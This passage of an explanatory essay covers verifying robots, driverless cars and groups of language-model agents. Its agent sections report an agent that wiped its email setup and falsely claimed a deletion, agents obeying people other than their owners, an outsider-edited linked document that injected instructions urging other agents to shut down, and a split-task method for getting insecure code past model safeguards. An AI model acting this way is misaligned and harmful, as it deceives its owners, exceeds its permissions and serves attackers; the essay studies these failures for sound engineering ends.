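Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect with simulated vehicles that predict and avoid one another. Only one vehicle used conformal regions in the two-vehicle test, but all of them did in the three-vehicle test. The researchers compared two methods. One calculates the regions once, and the other repeatedly collects new data under the current plan, retrains the forecasting program and recalculates the regions.

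| Test | Permitted share outside the region | Calculated once: outside | Trips completed safely | Repeated: outside | Trips completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 88.5% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calculating the regions only once made them much too small with three vehicles, and so large with two that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. Repeating the process helped in both cases, but it may not converge. In a version that didn't retrain the forecasting program, the regions started changing again when the researchers ran it for longer.

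Even then, each new region is valid for the plan that the robot has just used, while its next plan may be different. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add an allowance for this:

next radius = radius valid for the current plan + β × change in plan

β limits how far the person's path can shift for a given change in the robot's actions. In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian with a target of 90%, the share of paths inside the region fell to nearly zero for methods that calculated it once. Recalculating it without the allowance caused the same failure in the early rounds. With the allowance, the regions met the target throughout.

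However, the engineers have to know β and a region that is safe to start with. A small change in the robot's movement may decide whether the worker runs across or stays put, and no modest β would cover such an abrupt change in her path. The method also assumes that she reacts the same way in every round, which excludes a worker who stops looking after the robots have behaved safely for a month.

Seshia and colleagues suggest that a system should monitor its own assumptions while it runs. This helps only if the monitor detects a failed assumption early enough. It is too late once the worker is inside the robot's braking distance, but a monitor that detects that she no longer looks before crossing could slow the robots down in time.

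### A goal recogniser that a solver can check

Researchers can also verify the program that interprets people's behaviour. Goal Recognition with Interpretable Trees (GRIT), which infers drivers' goals, has a decision tree for each possible goal. Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021) trained the trees on recordings from three junctions and a roundabout in Germany. Each tree starts with a likelihood of 0.5 and multiplies it by a weight at every test. In one tree for going straight on, being in the correct lane multiplies the likelihood by 1.97 and pointing to the left multiplies it by 0.30, so a car that meets both conditions gets a likelihood of about 0.29.

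A neural network with memory was the most accurate method overall. GRIT was about as accurate at two of the four sites and slightly less accurate at the other two. GRIT was also much more accurate than a second deep-learning method for most of each journey.

Brewitt and colleagues then used a solver to check the trees, which took about 65 milliseconds per tree for each property. One property was that being in the correct lane for a goal never makes that goal less likely, all else being equal. This held for 43 of the 47 trees. Another concerned a car that has stopped with no stopped car in front of it. Oncoming traffic that the car would have to cross to reach a goal should never make that goal less likely. This held for 44 trees.

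At one junction, the researchers expected GRIT to favour going straight on whenever a car was in the straight-on lane. The solver found a counterexample in which the car had stopped far from the junction and pointed slightly left, and GRIT gave an 80% chance of a left turn. The researchers thought this prediction was reasonable. They then proved the weaker property that GRIT always gives a car in that lane more than a 20% chance of going straight on.

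These proofs cover the recogniser, not the drivers, but they can support a cautious plan. If a driverless car prepares for every goal to which GRIT assigns a probability of at least 10%, the last result ensures it will always be prepared for a car in that lane to go straight on.

### How companies justify driverless cars

Companies that operate driverless cars usually rely on a safety case, a structured argument that the cars are safe enough for a particular use. It can include proofs about parts of the software, but much of the evidence about other road users comes from simulation and experience on the road.

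Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a simulator can be accurate for one version of the driving software and wrong for the next. Suppose a new version very occasionally makes an odd movement that confuses human drivers. If the old version never did, the simulator's makers had no chance to check how simulated drivers should respond to it. Engineers who have only recorded the worker with stationary robots have the same problem. The objection is strongest for very rare accidents, and a simulator can still reveal many common faults.

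They also doubt that road tests can prove a car safe enough. They estimate that human drivers cause a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and testing would have to start again after any change to the software. At that speed, Waymo's 200 million miles amount to about 7 million hours, which is enough for a rough comparison with human drivers but far too little to show that its cars are a thousand times safer.

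Waymo's cars have so far crashed less often than human drivers. In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Austin was an exception (Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026)). Waymo itself reports 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026)).

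Crash rates have an advantage over a proof because they reflect how the cars fared among real reckless drivers and distracted pedestrians, so nobody has to assume how people behave. But they describe past software in particular cities, and they don't count dangerous behaviour that happened not to cause a crash.

School buses are an example. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, largely because nobody can rely on children to look before they cross. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall over software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses, and said it had installed the correction on every affected car by 17 November. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after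 the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, which adds that Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

The inquiry has not reached a conclusion, and the incident count doesn't account for how far the cars drove before and after the software fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

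At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for two other faults, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. The second fault concerns what the officer wants the car to do, which no forecast of the officer's movements would reveal.

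## Groups of language-model agents

Agents built on language models take instructions in words and use words to coordinate with one another. This makes them easy to assemble into groups, but the groups are hard to verify because no formal model describes how a language model will act on a given sentence.

Suppose the warehouse manager hands purchasing to three agents and writes, "We need packing tape by Friday, nothing too expensive." A planner splits the request into steps, a buyer searches suppliers' websites and places the order, and a checker compares the order with the request. Each agent is a language model inside an ordinary program. The program gives the model a text containing the agent's role, recent messages and notes from its memory. The model's reply may include a message to another agent or a request to use a tool, such as a payment service. The program carries out the request,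 adds the result to the text and runs the model again. All three agents may use the same model and differ only in their role descriptions.

If this were a Markov game, the text would be part of the state. A text of 100,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10^500,000 possible values, so nobody can list the states the way one can for the aisle.

### Four things to verify

Engineers who say they have verified such a group could mean any of four things:

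| What they verify | Example of a requirement | Precise specification? | Checkable model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrounding program | It never crashes or sends the same payment twice | Usually | Yes, the code itself |
| The message protocol | The buyer never pays before the checker approves | Yes | Yes, often a small one |
| The permissions | No payment above $500 without the manager's approval | Yes | Yes, if every tool request passes through one gate |
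| The models' conduct | The buyer orders what the manager meant | Rarely | No |

A model checker can confirm that the buyer never pays until a message marked "approved" arrives. But it treats the message only as a label, so it can't show whether the approving agent read the order first.

Permissions work like a shield, because the gate can refuse a request whatever the model writes. The rule in the table has a loophole, since the buyer could split a $900 order into two of $450. A limit of $1,000 a day on spending without approval would still allow the split, but it would cap the total. Engineers could then prove that the group never exceeds this limit, whatever the three models write. Assuming that a warehouse worker might do anything kept the robots parked, but the same assumption works here because the gate controls everything the agents can do. The group could still buy the wrong tape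 every day while staying within the limit.

A proof about what agents cannot do "without approval" still depends on the person who approves. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes how an approval button labelled "Update customer record" can hide a direct change to a live database. A job that involves five agents can also produce five approval requests, and people who get too many start approving them unread. In both cases the gate would work as proved, even though the person didn't know what they were approving.

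### Proofs written by AI

Proving software correct used to take too much work in nearly all cases. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires, but the specification alone took experts years, according to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026). In autumn 2026, two projects showed that AI can write such proofs in weeks.

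*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a library on random inputs to check for crashes. A fuzz test already defines what must not happen, so it can become a specification if it is extended from random inputs to every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

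Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used Google DeepMind's system of the same name to prove four properties of the compiled code of the library behind the messaging app Signal. Two are authentication and the secrecy of the handshake that starts a conversation. The third is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. The fourth is post-compromise security, which means that the conversation becomes secure again after such a theft.

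| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 fuzz-test entry points | A test program for one-to-one chats |
| Property | No crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication of messages |
| Processor type | RISC-V | AArch64 |
| Length of proof | About 180 million lines | About 6.5 million lines |
| Outside the proof | Other entry points, programs with several threads | Group chats, phone apps, key generation, side channels such as timing |

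Anthropic's proofs also assume a particular model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For example, a library that reads a price of $450 as $45 without crashing would pass. Most servers and desktop computers run x86 code, so a proof about the RISC-V version does not cover the code they run. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program of a common type running on Linux.

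While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). AlphaProof Code found no new flaws in Signal but detected known flaws in older versions, according to a *Wired* article quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). Detecting these known flaws is evidence that the specification was strong enough to exclude real bugs.

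A small program called a proof checker accepts only valid steps, so nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that state the required properties and describe how the processor works. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the Signal proof doesn't cover the whole library, and *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists the missing parts.

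Formal verification can miss bugs in code that its proofs do not cover. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) found 13 vulnerabilities in two formally verified cryptographic libraries. Nine were in code outside the proofs, and one of those had caused decryption failures in Signal.

### Would cheap proof solve the problem?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would make proofs cheap enough to use for much more software. If a language model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so the model's errors do no harm. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

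The argument applies well to the programs that surround agents. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, had the model Opus 5.5 translate the toolkit's code into formal models. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Some of the bugs were race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

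Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agree that those bugs were real. They reply that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the code is correct, because the hard part is now getting the model and the specification right. When researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a widely used database, Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of a well-known paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such specifications from leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program.

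A specification can also differ from the claim it is meant to express. Researchers gave one translation model the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The model's formal version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so there was no case to check and the false step became provable. Similarly, "the buyer never pays an unknown supplier" is easy to prove in a model of the system where the payment service refuses every request.

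Human review of the specification is the usual remedy. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents write the proofs while the researchers compare the formal specification with the published cryptographic standard, test it and prove general properties of it. This works because a published standard exists, which is not the case for an informal instruction such as "nothing too expensive".

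Conduct raises a further problem, because reducing the computation needed to search for a proof helps only if a proof exists. Suppose the engineers want to prove that no web page can trick the buyer into ordering from a fraudulent supplier. If even one page can, the claim is false and no amount of computing will prove it. They could instead try to prove that such tricks rarely work, but they would need to know how often the buyer will see each kind of page, and that would change once a fraudster found a page that works and used it as often as possible.

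AI can also help build verifiers for neural networks, as it did with Vibecheck. However, the largest language tasks in the 2026 competition involved small classifiers rather than models that write text and use tools.

### How these groups fail

The best-known study of failures in such groups is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They developed a list of 14 failure types from 150 records of agents at work, then applied it to more than 1,600 records from seven systems. The systems failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks. Those rates describe the models of the time and different tasks for each system, so they say little about how often current groups fail. The types of failure are more informative:

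| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating a finished step, not recognising when to stop |
| Problems between agents | 32% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent |
| Checking the result | 24% | Stopping too early, approving a wrong answer |

The categories don't show who was at fault. "Problems between agents" includes cases where an agent's action contradicts its own reasoning, which can happen with only one agent. These cases make up 13% of all failures, and without them the category's share falls to 19%.

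In one of the study's examples, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent could see that the username had to be a phone number but didn't mention this, and the supervisor didn't ask. The login failed repeatedly. Either agent could have prevented the failure, so blaming one of them would be arbitrary. Changing the role descriptions in one system raised its success rate by 9.4% without a change of language model, which suggests that some of the fault lay with the designers.

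*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can collude when people want them to compete. In one of its examples, two language models were trained on different national rules for making way for an emergency vehicle. They failed in about three quarters of simulated encounters, compared with about one in 20 for models without this training. Each model followed its own country's rule correctly, so both would have passed if verified separately.

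The report also discusses an experiment by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt on misuse. An attacker who wanted code with security holes gave the difficult but harmless parts of the job to a capable model with strong safeguards, and the harmful parts to a weaker model without them. Together the models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than 3% of the time alone. Each of the capable model's answers was harmless on its own, so a rule about its outputs could prevent this only by also blocking a great deal of ordinary programming help.

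In a 2026 experiment, *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave agents email accounts, persistent memory and control of a computer. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, some of them trying to cause trouble, and the paper describes 11 cases. The researchers chose these cases for what they illustrate, so the cases don't show how often the agents fail.

In one case, an agent had promised someone other than its owner to keep a secret, and that person then asked the agent to delete the email containing the secret. The agent was clearly at fault, because it had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its whole email setup and reported success while the message was still on the provider's server. In another case, two agents instructed to relay each other's messages kept a conversation going for at least nine days. Every reply followed the instructions,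 and the fault came from the combination of the two agents. A limit on the number of messages would have stopped the conversation, and engineers could have proved in advance that the limit would work.

Security guidance for such groups also has gaps. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats on a three-point scale and set 2 as the minimum average. The lowest average, 1.23, was for threats that arise because the same request can lead to different actions at different times. The researchers drew up the threats with the help of generative AI, so the scores measure how well the guidance covers the threats, not how often they occur.

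### What changes after a test

Suppose the purchasing agents handle 300 test orders without a mistake. As with the robots' simulated meetings, this supports an upper limit on the failure rate, here about 1%. But that limit applies only to the models and memories the engineers tested, and both can change without anyone retraining an agent.

The text that a model reads changes most often. In a long conversation, the manager's original request may no longer fit in the context window, or may remain only as a summary that omits "by Friday". Memory lasts longer, but it can be in many different states. With only 20 yes-or-no notes about the manager's preferences, there are more than a million possible states, and a test that starts with an empty memory covers one of them.

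Shared memory spreads errors from one agent to another. Suppose the buyer misreads an email and writes in the shared memory that the manager has approved a supplier for orders of any size. The planner and the checker read the note and act on it. Both behave correctly given what they have read, but the checker is no longer an independent safeguard because it relies on the buyer's note.

*Agents of Chaos* includes a deliberate version of this. An outsider persuaded an agent to store a link to an online document that contained rules for its chat server and that the outsider could edit. The outsider later added harmful instructions, and the agent tried to carry them out, for example by trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent. A test the day before the edit would have found nothing wrong, and the only thing that changed afterwards was a document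 outside the system.

Engineers can prove some useful properties of an agent's memory. *PerMIT* (2026) compares two runs of an agent's program that may differ in whether someone pasted in text and in what that text said. Its theorem establishes that both runs perform the same operations, give the same replies and end with the same protected memory. Pasted text alone therefore can't redirect the agent. A proof checker has accepted the theorem for a single user, but the extension to many users and the probability limits have no machine-checked proof yet. The property concerns where a note came from, so the manager can still endorse a false one.

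Providers also replace the model itself. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, although the service kept the same name. If the three purchasing agents came from three providers that each updated monthly, the group would change about every ten days, and a test of the old combination would not cover the new one.

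Engineers can limit these changes by keeping the model version fixed, repeating the tests after each update and clearing the memory regularly. Clearing the memory brings an agent closer to the state they tested, but also removes the preferences that made the agent useful. A proof that the gate enforces the $1,000 limit does not depend on these steps, because it holds for any text the models might write.

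### Do the agents know what others know?

For the group to work, the planner has to notice that the buyer doesn't know about Friday, and the buyer has to work out what the manager would consider expensive. Both have to keep track of what a particular person or agent knows and wants at that moment, whereas language models that stand in for participants in a study predict what a typical person would do.

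Psychologists test the first part of this with false-belief stories. For example, someone puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and someone else moves it to a cupboard. A child who understands false beliefs says the first person will look in the drawer. In a study published in 2024, Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 such tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. A year earlier, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such stories, such as making a container transparent, could lead an older model to the wrong answer.

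*SimpleToM*, by Yuling Gu and colleagues, is more relevant to agents because it tests whether models use what they infer. In one story, a shopper takes a can of crisps to the till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o was right 96% of the time about whether the person in such stories knew of the problem. It was right only about half the time, no better than guessing, about what the person would do next, such as pay or complain. It was right 15% of the time about whether the person's behaviour was reasonable, because it blamed people for ignoring things they couldn't have known. Newer models may well do better, but the gap shows why a good score on questions about people's beliefs doesn't establish that an agent will take those beliefs into account when it acts.

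In 2023, Huao Li and colleagues tested a group of three language-model agents that searched connected rooms for bombs and had to cooperate to defuse them. The agents answered questions about their own knowledge more accurately than questions about what their teammates knew. Keeping a written record of what they had learned improved both their answers and their teamwork, but a false entry in such a record can mislead the agent that keeps it.

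There is less evidence about whether agents track what their users want. In *Agents of Chaos*, several agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners. They understood the instructions but didn't consider whose wishes they were supposed to serve. Restricting agents to commands from the owner's account can fix part of this, but the buying agent would still need to know whether its owner would rather pay more or get the tape late.

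Unlike the warehouse robots, agents that communicate in words can ask each other questions. Before the buyer pays, the checker could ask it what the deadline is. If the buyer answers "Monday", the checker has caught a mistake with one message. But a buyer that correctly answers "Friday" could still choose a supplier that delivers on Monday, just as GPT-4o correctly identified what the shopper believed and still predicted the wrong action.
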